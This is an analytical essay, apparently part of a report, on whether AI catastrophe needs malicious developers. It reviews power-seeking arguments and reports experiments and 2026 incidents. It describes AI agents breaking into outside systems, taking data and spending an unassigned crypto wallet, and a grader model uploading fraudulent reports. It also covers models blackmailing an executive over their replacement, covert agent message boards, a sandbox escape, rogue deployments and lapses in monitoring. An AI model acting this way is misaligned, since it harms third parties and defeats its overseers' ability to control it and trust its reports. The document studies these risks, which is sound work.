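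In Tarsney's reconstruction of the argument, the random draw represents our ignorance of an agent's goals, so supporters don't need to believe that training picks goals at random. If most goals would lead an agent to seek power, developers have to remove that tendency, and they may find it hard to be very confident before deployment that they have succeeded. Tarsney says it is unclear how hard this will be. Omohundro originally made a similar claim, describing his drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". On this version of the argument, developers who know about the problem and work on it are safer than those who don't, although they may not be safe enough.

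### Learning values from human text

In older versions of the argument, programmers usually give a machine one simple goal. Thorstad quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The system gives everyone alive tumours, because that is the fastest way to test treatments. It follows the instruction exactly but has no information about what the people who gave the instruction would object to.

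Language models are different because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about what people object to. Thorstad put Russell's case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best available. It suggested sensible research strategies, and when he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it answered no, because the point of curing cancer was to save lives and reduce suffering. He concludes that we can't assume future systems will have to be given goals as crudely specified as the one in Russell's story.

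This is a good objection to Russell's story, but it is weaker against the argument as a whole. The model's answer shows only that it could say what was wrong with the plan. Con artists also know what their victims would object to, and they use that knowledge to deceive them. Bostrom would say that a system can know what is good without being motivated to do it. Reward misspecification could produce such a system in practice if training rewarded a result that the system knew its developer would not want. Bengio also notes that although OpenAI designed ChatGPT to avoid bad behaviour, users found ways around its restrictions within months. That was misuse, but it suggests that the good behaviour was not deeply ingrained.

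Human-like values would not necessarily be safe either. As Thorstad says, most people have no interest in ruling the world, but some have tried, and a system trained on human writing would have learned about them too. Researchers have tested how language models behave when their goals conflict with their instructions.

### Limited goals

A highly capable system might not have the kind of goal that makes unlimited power useful, or it might have no goals at all. Gallow asks why a system couldn't play chess, manage your finances and direct air traffic without wanting to, since most technology already performs tasks without wanting anything. Bengio thinks the safest kind of AI would have no agency, only a scientific understanding of the world, and could still be immensely useful.

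Bostrom argues that even a modest goal could lead an agent to use more and more resources. Suppose an agent's goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, there might still be a tiny chance that it had miscounted or that some of them didn't meet the specifications. It could use more resources to check, and then to check its checks. Each check would be worth less than the one before, but the agent would continue as long as no other action served its goal better.

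Bostrom's example only works if the agent can acquire extra resources without giving up anything it cares about, and if it always chooses whatever has the highest expected value, however slight the improvement. An agent satisfied with being 99% sure that it had met its goal would stop acquiring resources. Tarsney assumes in his own model that agents maximise expected value, but he is sceptical of arguments that any sufficiently advanced agent must do so. The example is therefore a reason not to assume that a small goal guarantees safety, but it does not show that capable systems will generally behave like this.

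The better reply is that developers have reasons to build agents even if they don't have to. Tarsney thinks it debatable whether a sufficiently capable system must be an agent, but he expects developers to make increasingly agentic systems anyway, because a system that can carry out complicated plans by itself can replace human labour. Bengio expects competition to have the same effect, since companies fighting for market share and armies preparing for cyberwar may find that systems work better with more autonomy. He imagines a military AI that is given the task of destroying an enemy's computer infrastructure and comes to treat the enemy's people as obstacles.

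If that is right, a safe design might not protect us even if it existed, because developers might have good commercial reasons not to use it. A developer who knowingly chose a more dangerous design for those reasons might well be reckless.

### From a possible danger to an inevitable one

Some writers conclude only that well-meaning builders could cause a catastrophe, and others that they almost certainly would. Bengio is in the first group, and concludes only that bad intent isn't necessary. He thinks the simplest way for a rogue AI to arise is for someone who wants to kill people to build one on purpose, but that one could also arise through unintended subgoals or competition. He repeatedly grants that a dangerous system won't necessarily be built just because it could be.

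Bostrom went further in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he feared that existential catastrophe would be the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligence. Gallow notes that Bostrom hedged most of his claims and said only that we could begin to see the outlines of an argument for this one. Yudkowsky was less cautious. Gallow quotes his 2023 claim that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI in anything like current circumstances is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". In 2025, he and Soares extended this warning to every developer.

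The critics weaken this strong conclusion much more than the weak one. Gallow thinks the instrumental convergence thesis is mostly false, but that the grains of truth in it may give us reasons to worry. Thorstad argues that the leading arguments fail to establish that AI agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, which doesn't show that they wouldn't. Neither offers a reason to think that a catastrophe requires a malicious builder. Both think the case for expecting a catastrophe is poor, and someone who agreed could reasonably consider one very unlikely.

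To see how much more the strong conclusion needs, consider a version of the argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which Thorstad sets out as six claims about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
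4. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity is fully disempowered.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith assesses each claim on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, so we can multiply the probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 50% chance. The chance that all six are true is then one in 64, or about 1.6%. Few people would accept that risk to everyone alive from any other industry, so even someone quite doubtful about every claim could think the danger worth regulating. Yudkowsky and Soares need an overall probability close to 95%. That would require each claim to be more than 99% likely, so a serious objection to any one of them is enough to prevent it. Someone who gave each claim a 10% chance would get an overall probability of one in a million, and might reject both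 conclusions.

A developer's intent and care can matter a great deal even if catastrophe is likely whoever builds the system. If careless developers had a 90% chance of causing a disaster and careful ones had a 45% chance, both risks would be terrifying, but having the careful developers would halve the risk. Intent and care would be irrelevant only if the best available methods failed about as often as no method at all.

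Bostrom, like Bensinger, thinks the importance of intent depends on control. If designers can reliably engineer a system's goals, knowing who will build it helps us predict how it will behave. The orthogonality thesis helps explain why, since a system that could have almost any goal could also have the one its designers intended. So the strong conclusion depends less on the theory of goals than on the engineering judgement that nobody using present methods can give a superintelligent system the goals they want it to have, or notice in time that they have failed. Gallow thinks we cannot settle questions like this by reasoning alone, and that we need more careful empirical work on what future AI systems are likely to want, if they want anything.

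## What experiments and incidents show across developers

Researchers have tested many models, and some AI systems have broken into real organisations' computers. For each case, we need to know whether anyone asked for the harmful behaviour and whether models from different developers behave the same way. If only one company's models did harm, that company's carelessness might explain it.

### Models in staged situations

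Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the best-known experiment to compare developers, gave 16 models from companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI the job of an email assistant in a simulated firm. In some versions the firm planned to replace the model, and in others it changed course in a way that conflicted with the goal it had given the model. Models from every developer did harm in at least some versions without being told to, for example by blackmailing an executive. The rates varied widely between models, which suggests that how a developer trains a model matters.

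The experiment shows that models can behave harmfully without being asked to, but it doesn't show how often this will happen in real offices. Anthropic wrote the scenario so that the models had few harmless ways to reach their goals, whereas a real assistant could usually ask someone or do nothing. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that the goals testers write into a model's instructions also significantly influence how deceptively it behaves.

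The models may also have been playing a role. An executive with a secret and an assistant about to be replaced suggest a blackmail story, and the human writing that models are trained on contains many such stories. Models also reason about what a test is for, sometimes wrongly. OpenAI describes a model that may correctly recognise a safety test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction. A bad result could therefore reflect a mistaken guess about what the testers wanted.

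Role-playing is reassuring only if the model behaves differently when the situation is real. A model that blackmails someone because a fictional plot seems to call for it would send the same email from a real account if it mistook the situation for fiction.

### Side effects of training

Other experiments change a model's training and look for effects that the trainers didn't ask for. The best known is *Emergent Misalignment*, by Betley and colleagues. As *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts, Betley's team took models that already behaved well and trained them further on answers containing code with security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, as expected, but they also became toxic and behaved badly when asked general questions unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

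As controls, Betley and colleagues trained some models on secure code and others on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. Neither group developed the broader misbehaviour, so flawed code alone was not enough to cause it. One natural explanation is that a model learns something about the kind of assistant that would insert a security flaw into someone's program without telling them, and then behaves like that assistant elsewhere.

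In this experiment, people did ask for the insecure code, which was itself bad, but nobody asked for the other bad behavior. That matters for downstream developers, who often train a model further on a narrow set of examples and may test it only on the task they care about. The experiment also shows that a small change in how the examples are framed can prevent the problem, so a developer who knows this can try it.

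Training can reward cheating by accident, so cheating is a more realistic starting point than sabotaged code, which few companies would deliberately use to train an assistant. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developer did not intend. A model that learned to cheat on programming exercises from Anthropic's real training also began to misbehave in unrelated ways, although Anthropic had not trained it to do so. Anthropic had first given the model information about how to cheat, so the study does not measure how often models discover cheating for themselves. It also covered only one company's models.

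The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that behaviour in experiments like these may not carry over to real use. By the summer of 2026, such experiments could be compared with cases outside the laboratory.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the most serious of these cases. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. Most of the trouble came from a research model that it did not intend to release. OpenAI ran the models with weaker safeguards than customers' versions have, to learn what they could do. Each agent had to exploit a piece of software inside an isolated virtual computer and retrieve a hidden answer.

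Some agents got onto the internet and looked for the answers there. They ended up breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained login credentials and a limited amount of private data. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, also copied some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI describes these as dangerous actions "that no human directed".

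OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to training. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly looked for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools. The training reinforced this cheating, and OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to try similar things in the July tests. This is reward misspecification, as with the Lego bricks, but it happened in a frontier model and affected another company.

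The difficulty of the tests also contributed. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some may have had no solution. The agents rarely gave up. They set up an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the right answer through cheating, but they carried on because they had read that the test also checked how an answer was found. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the later part of the break-in did not raise their scores.

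Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. This closely resembles Bostrom's instrumental convergence, since the agents were gathering resources before they knew exactly how they would use them. However, the agents were doing a hacking exercise, where collecting credentials is normal, which makes this weaker evidence. It would be stronger evidence if an agent started collecting passwords while doing someone's accounts.

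Some commentators concluded that the system merely did what it was told, because OpenAI had asked for hacking. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, disagreed, telling Scientific American that breaking into an outside firm was "definitely on the list of not okay" methods. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* accepts that the AI was in some sense following instructions, but argues that misalignment was always going to happen this way, with people giving a system a goal and forgetting to rule out a terrible way of reaching it, as in the story of the machine that makes paperclips out of everything.

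The agents' written reasoning also counts against the idea that they simply misunderstood. One noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and went on anyway. Others refused to take part, and one called the group's actions "clearly unethical". If this reasoning is accurate, at least some of the agents realized that people would object. That would make the breach misalignment in DeepMind's sense, which depends on what the system knew. But a model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to how it reached its answer. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* warns that future models may learn to leave things out of it.

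In DeepMind's terms, another incident from the same month was a mistake rather than misalignment. OpenAI reports that Irregular, a security company that tests its models, told some of them to attack a fictional target in a simulated environment and said that they had no internet access. The environment was set up wrongly and did give them access, and the fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain. A model mistook the real website for part of the simulation and attacked it. The fault lay mostly with the people who set up the test, but the website's owner would have had no way to tell whether the attack came from a mistake or from misalignment.

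The Hugging Face breach is good evidence that a developer can cause harm it does not want, but weaker evidence of how the same models would behave with customers. After the breach, OpenAI tested how often a model compromised infrastructure during the same kind of exercise. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. Transformer, a publication about AI, counters that AI companies run models internally without such guardrails, and that the UK's AI Security Institute has found general methods of bypassing GPT-5.6's guardrails.

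Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk, said that people worry about models that pretend to pursue one goal while pursuing another, but that the breach showed no sign of this (Fortune, 2026). The agents were trying to get the answers to a test, which was the goal OpenAI had given them.

### Agents with ordinary tasks

An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website a few weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, it was not meant to hack anything. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

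OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. In the early hours of 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and got the server to carry out the agent's instructions without an account or password. It retrieved both public and non-public data, read parts of the server's program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or other personal information.

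OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed the agency that runs the portal, which noticed the message the next day and confirmed on 15 September that the weakness existed. The agency's confirmation makes this case more valuable as evidence than most incidents of this kind, for which we have only the developer's word. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised the company's response.

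Nobody had asked the agent to break in, and the task did not require it. A human researcher who couldn't get some figures from a government website would normally write to the agency or do without them. The agent could also have submitted its report without the figures, so the main objection to the simulated firm, that the scenario was written to leave the AI little choice, does not apply here.

OpenAI began to publish such cases systematically in September, when it released six reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October there were 19 reports. The earliest incident dated from January and the latest from 6 October, but most had happened in May or June and only became known months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

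In one incident, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked its request. In another, a model needed to make a payment to complete a task. It found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it, reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned" and spent some of it. Both models had considered in their written reasoning whether they were allowed to do this. In the October case, a model whose job was to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found.

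| Incident (2026) | What the agent was there to do | What it did | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, June | Research medical spending | Broke into the portal and took non-public data | Internal run with reduced safeguards |
| Hospital bed data, June | Complete a research task | Bypassed access controls | Internal run of an internal model |
| Cryptocurrency wallet, June | Complete a test task | Spent someone else's money | Testing |
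| Hugging Face, July | Solve hacking exercises in isolation | Broke into another company | Internal evaluation with reduced safeguards |
| Automated grader, October | Grade an evaluation | Tried to upload fraudulent reports | Internal use |

In all five cases OpenAI was running the model itself, so no customer could have given a malicious instruction, but outsiders were still affected. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity" by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Some of this activity was fairly harmless. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes agents that used a public wiki as a message board, and reports that OpenAI said nothing about it for weeks.

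These disclosures help explain why MIT's incident tracker contains so few cases from before deployment. At OpenAI, at least, a good deal went wrong that outsiders did not hear about, and the company itself did not notice much of it for months.

Automated grading may explain part of the pattern. In the hospital data case, the grading model marked some of the agent's answers right and others wrong, and did not consistently flag how the agent had obtained them. Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, attributes the Hugging Face breach to a scoring program that fails to detect cheating and so rewards it, making it more likely next time. If he is right, the cause is an ordinary weakness in a method that many developers use. OpenAI says it has since improved its grading and blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation.

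### Evidence from other developers

The incidents so far all come from OpenAI, and might only show that it was careless in the summer of 2026. The best evidence about other companies is *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It lists 44 cases in which an agent knowingly acted against its user's intentions. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, so the main criticism of the simulated firm does not apply to these cases.

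METR found 18 of the 44 cases while measuring what models could do. Another 24 came from public documents, and METR believes most of these happened during real use. Companies shared the last two anonymously. In 25 cases the agent both exceeded its task and tried to hide something, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice about pressing global problems, picks out two examples. An OpenAI model crashed the server it was working on and then tried to hack METR's infrastructure. An Anthropic model escaped from a restricted environment onto the open internet.

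Of the 24 cases from public documents, 21 come from Anthropic's own reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. This split probably reflects how much each company publishes, so ranking the companies by these numbers would be a mistake. A developer that never looked for such behaviour, or never reported it, would have no cases in the count. METR also acknowledges that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

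Customers see milder versions of the same behavior. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a researcher complains that the models he uses are sloppy and oversell their work. He is writing mainly about Anthropic's models, though he expects most of it to apply to others. He also acknowledges that he gives them unusually difficult tasks whose results are hard to check, which makes such problems more common and easier to see. Overselling could have a similar cause to the more serious behavior, since work that only looks finished may earn the same reward as finished work.

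All of these companies are American, and a Chinese developer might train its models differently. Axel Højmark and Ezra Newman of Apollo Research were reading through standard tests of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, when they happened to notice that the model occasionally reasoned about how its actions might affect later training (*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, 2026). For instance, it might consider that a bad action now could be reinforced and make similar actions more likely in future. Nothing in the tests had mentioned training or future models.

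In the examples Højmark and Newman found, the model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developer wanted. That is hardly harmful and arguably conscientious, but it worries them because a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to keep those goals, by behaving well until training ended. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of reasoning about how to earn rewards, which would make it another unplanned product of training, and they do not report that Z.ai wanted it.

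Other tests of GLM-5.3 found behaviour closer to the American cases. Irregular, the company whose misconfigured test sent an OpenAI model to a real website, also assessed GLM-5.3's hacking abilities. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model cheated to get correct answers and violated its instructions. Z.ai has published the model's weights, so it cannot correct every copy, whereas OpenAI could correct its own systems.

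### How much the agreement between models proves

Unrequested misbehaviour has appeared in models from several American companies and at least two Chinese ones. This would be very strong evidence if the companies had worked in isolation, but they build similar kinds of network, train them on overlapping internet text and refine them with similar kinds of reinforcement learning. A problem in any of these shared data or methods would show up in all their models.

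Some models may also have learned directly from the outputs of others, a process called distillation. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that distillation is not the major factor in the rapid progress of Chinese developers, although people often cite it. The article also notes that simple methods exist for extracting the reasoning of leading models, and that Chinese companies could use them on a large scale. If the GLM-5.3 model had learned from the reasoning of an American model, it could have picked up that model's bad behavior. Apollo, METR and Irregular also each test models from more than one company, so a flaw in a test could make several unrelated models look bad in the same way.

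A formula from survey statistics gives an idea of how much this matters. If the results for every pair of models have the same correlation ρ, then n models tell us about as much about the average as this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the results of 16 models have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much evidence as 16/8.5, or slightly less than two, independent models. With a correlation of 0.1, they provide as much as 6.4. These correlations are only illustrations, but a table of 16 models from many companies may contain much less evidence than it appears to.

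Because these results all come from one family of methods, they do little to show that any possible method of building AI would produce dangerous systems. They are much stronger evidence that present methods produce unwanted behaviour in the hands of many different companies. If the shared method is the cause, every developer that uses it may see the same behaviour. A regulator would mostly be dealing with those developers, and even Yudkowsky and Soares limit their forecast to techniques like today's.

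The evidence is also limited because all of these developers, as far as anyone knows, wanted a useful product that followed instructions. The incidents show that harm does not require bad intent, but they can't show whether intent affects the risk. Similarly, a study of crashes among sober drivers could show that sober people crash, but not whether drinking makes a difference. To find out whether intent matters, we would have to compare these developers with others who wanted something worse, so testing more companies of the same kind would not help.

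### From a break-in to a catastrophe

None of these incidents was close to catastrophic. The agents took some data, spent someone's cryptocurrency and made a lot of work for several security teams. We can't infer from them that future systems will cause mass death, or damage that no company could pay for, without further assumptions about what those systems will be able to do, what they will tend to do and whether anyone will stop them.

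METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concludes that the agents plausibly could have started a small one but lacked the means to make it highly robust against efforts to detect it and shut it down. The companies gave METR unusual access, including to their most capable internal models, but the companies could withdraw without anyone being told and could remove non-public information. METR also avoided comparing the companies.

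When progress was easy to check, the agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. In a June progress report, METR (2026) noted that they did much worse on tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent. Those are the abilities a system would need most if people were trying to stop it. None of the agents in METR's 44 cases had effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all.

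That last finding is less comforting after the Hugging Face breach, where the agents didn't need to be stealthy because nobody was looking in the right place. OpenAI's monitoring software would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems, but it was not running on those tests. Staff had also seen an agent using the message board in late May, and the people who dealt with a related security problem in July did not realise what it meant.

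Willingness is harder to judge. The incidents do not refute Thorstad's objection that known training errors fall far short of a willingness to disempower humanity. An agent that will break into a website for some statistics may still refuse to hurt people, and several of the agents at Hugging Face refused even to break in. Developers may also get better at removing the behaviour. OpenAI says it now rewards models for recognising that a task is impossible and stopping.

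But the incidents do support Bengio's reply that the damage depends on a system's power as well as on the size of its error. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a trivial aim, and the break-in was serious because they were good at hacking. A more capable agent that behaved the same way might disable a hospital's computers while trying to obtain some missing figures, and patients could die even though the agent did not intend to harm them. A catastrophe would require wider disruption, such as an agent interfering with a power grid or a great many computers at once, and we can't tell from the incidents so far how likely that is.

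The risk depends heavily on how fast the agents' weaker abilities improve compared with the safeguards around them. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months of its assessment. OpenAI took almost two months to record that one of its agents had broken into a government website, and another four weeks to tell the government.

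## Where intent and care still matter

The companies behind those incidents all wanted useful products, so the incidents are weak evidence of what AI would do for people who wanted a catastrophe. Some of the most feared disasters require such a person. Anyone who engineered a virus capable of killing millions would probably mean it to kill, and someone would have to release it. If AI is dangerous mainly because it helps such people, the case for policing its use is much stronger.

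### Help for people who mean harm

One fear is that AI could teach a beginner enough practical biology to make a weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial to test something like this. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks in a real laboratory to work alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet. About half, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

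Only four of the 77 people with AI and five of the 76 without it completed the three core tasks. The models often gave wrong answers on the more technical steps, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

This null result is weaker evidence than it sounds. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of people to succeed without AI and 40% with it. Because so few succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The people with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The data are therefore compatible with AI slightly hindering beginners or more than doubling their chances, but they make a tenfold improvement very unlikely, at least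 for those models and users.

Most of the models in the trial are now about a year and a half old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. A malicious group could work for years, while each participant had at most 156 hours. It could also include someone with enough training to notice when a model is wrong. But a real attacker would have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the participants did not. The trial is still a useful warning that a model can do very well on written biology tests without helping a beginner much at a laboratory bench.

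In a computer attack, the model can do the work itself. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on a simulated company network. The UK institute built the network with stronger defences than one it had used in April, and with no deliberate way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and cost $168.

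The conditions helped the models in several ways. The institute had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup mistake gave them more initial access than intended. The network had automated defences, but no security team was watching it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users, which gave the models less to search but also fewer ways in. However, the models had no internet access, and the institute thinks they can probably do more than they did here.

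The institute did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, or whether they could avoid detection on a defended network. Even so, an attacker who can hand over the whole job does not need to learn how to do it. The biology trial tested whether people could do delicate work by hand after reading a model's advice, which is a much harder way to turn AI's knowledge into harm. AI may therefore make serious cyberattacks easy before it makes biological attacks easy, but some of the difference between the two results may be due to the age of the models.

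If a beginner can buy an attack for $168, the developer's safeguards are the main obstacle. OpenAI told The Guardian that it had released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on risky hacking help, and that it vets people who want broader access. These choices matter a great deal, even though the malicious intent would be the user's.

Hacking skill is just as dangerous in an agent that breaks into networks without being asked, as OpenAI's agent did with the Medicare portal. The institute's results are therefore reason to worry about misalignment as well as misuse.

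### The bad principal problem

Safeguards against misuse work only if the model puts its developer's wishes above the user's. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) define alignment as the extent to which an AI system acts as its developer intended. Under this definition, alignment is desirable only if the developer's intentions are good. They use the term "bad principal problem" for cases where those intentions are bad, where the principal is whoever the system is aligned with.

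Totalitarian governments are the main example. A dictator who wanted AI to watch the population would have two reasons to welcome progress in alignment. It would make the system better at the job and less likely to cause an accident that hurt him. If the system were unreliable, he might not use it at all.

The problem does not arise when someone other than the principal wants to misuse the system. If a customer asks a chatbot for help with a poisoning, a chatbot that is well aligned with a decent developer will refuse. Guest and colleagues describe what can happen when a model is too obedient to the user. OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible, and only later to be harmless. When a tester of the earlier version pretended to be an anti-AI radical, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named some. OpenAI never meant to release that version, but a user who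 has a released model's weights can often turn it back into something similar, and whoever does this becomes the new principal. In 2023, researchers had already largely removed the safety features of some language models for a few hundred dollars.

Solving misalignment could therefore make misuse worse. To see when it would, let *a* be the chance that a system does what its principal wants, and *b* the chance that the principal wants a catastrophe. Let *m* be the chance that a disobedient system causes one, and *h* the chance that an obedient system does so for a malicious principal. Then:

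risk = (1 − a) × m + a × b × h

With invented figures of 10% for *m*, 50% for *h* and 1% for *b*, raising *a* from 50% to 100% cuts the risk from 5.25% to 0.5%. But malice accounts for about a twentieth of the risk before the increase and all of it afterwards. If *b* were 30%, the same increase in *a* would raise the risk from 12.5% to 15%. Better alignment increases the risk whenever *b* × *h* is greater than *m*.

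Guest and colleagues still think alignment work is extremely valuable, and nothing in the incidents so far suggests that *b* is near 30% for the leading developers.

### Care, competence and incentives

A developer can have good intentions without being careful, and can be careful without being competent enough to prevent a mistake. The AI Security Institute has no product to sell and had help with its network from a security company and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, but it still set the network up wrongly. The error affected only a measurement, because the network had no connection to the internet. Irregular had also meant to block internet access in the test that let an OpenAI model attack a real website. Even skilled people will make errors, so a careful developer adds a second barrier in case the first fails.

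A developer that knows exactly how risky its system is can still have an incentive to release it at others' expense. Guest and colleagues call this the "dangerous valley". A developer will not release a very badly aligned system, because a disaster would hurt the developer too. Releasing a very well aligned system is fairly safe. Between these extremes, the developer can expect to gain from a release even though everyone else can expect to lose.

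For example, suppose a release would earn a company $10 billion, and a catastrophe would cost the company $20 billion and other people $1 trillion. If the company counts only its own losses, it will release the system at any risk below 50%. If it counts everyone's losses, the risk has to be below about 1%. An improvement that cuts the system's risk from 60% to 20% would therefore put the public in more danger, because the company would now release a system it would otherwise have withheld.

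Intent does matter in this example, because a company that cared about other people would consider their losses as well as its own. But if a less scrupulous rival is about to release something similar, the company may decide that by holding back it would lose customers without protecting anyone.

Developers' safety practices seem to differ. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published safety grades that an expert panel had given seven developers. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, while the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) each got an F. None of the seven got more than a D for its plans to control AI systems as capable as people. The grades mostly measure policies and openness, and we don't know how well either predicts accidents.

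A company's effect on its own models is easier to show. OpenAI tested its models with requests meant to get around their safeguards against hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. This would stop many casual attackers, but persistent ones are harder to stop. If each request had an independent chance of getting through, someone who made ten would have had a 99.5% chance of at least one success with GPT-5.6 Sol, and would still have a 59% chance with Astra. Monitoring therefore matters as well as refusals, and OpenAI has expanded it for users it considers high-risk. Astra is also much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, so each failure of the safeguards could do more damage.

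### Should the most careful developer build first?

If care reduces the risk, it might be best for the most careful developer to get ahead of the others. Anthropic defends a version of this view in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It believes that AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, but it builds AI anyway as a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others.

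The argument for building first needs four premises, although people often leave out the last:

1. Someone will build very powerful AI whether or not the careful developer does.
2. Whoever builds it first will have a large influence on what happens next.
3. The careful developer is less likely than its rivals to cause a catastrophe.
4. Trying to be first will not make the careful developer much less careful, or its rivals much faster.

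The first premise is plausible for any one company, since its rivals would carry on if it stopped, but less plausible for all of them together. If every leading developer continues only because it correctly expects the others to, an agreement or a law that stopped them all would make the premise false. Stopping them all would be easier than with a cheap technology, because few organisations can afford to build a frontier model, but enforcing the agreement or law across countries would be hard.

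The second premise depends on how long a lead lasts. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's earlier simulated attack. By November, two OpenAI models had completed a considerably harder one. A lead of a few months gives a company some influence over customers, lawmakers and other developers' habits, but it doesn't stop others from building a dangerous system later.

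A careful developer lowers the total risk of catastrophe only if it takes a careless developer's place or makes the others safer, by sharing research or showing that precautions are affordable. Suppose five developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is about 22.6%. If a careful developer with a 1% chance replaces one of the five, the total falls to 19.4%. If it joins them instead, the total rises to 23.4%.

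A lead could last much longer if AI became good enough to build better AI, because the leading company might then improve its AI faster than its competitors. That would make the second premise true. But developers would also have less time to notice and correct mistakes, so even a careful developer would be most likely to fail in the same situation where being first matters most.

The refusal rates and the widely varying rates of blackmail in Anthropic's simulated firm give the third premise some support, but only for harms that developers already know how to test for. A company may be much better than its rivals at preventing blackmail but no better at controlling a system far more capable than its staff.

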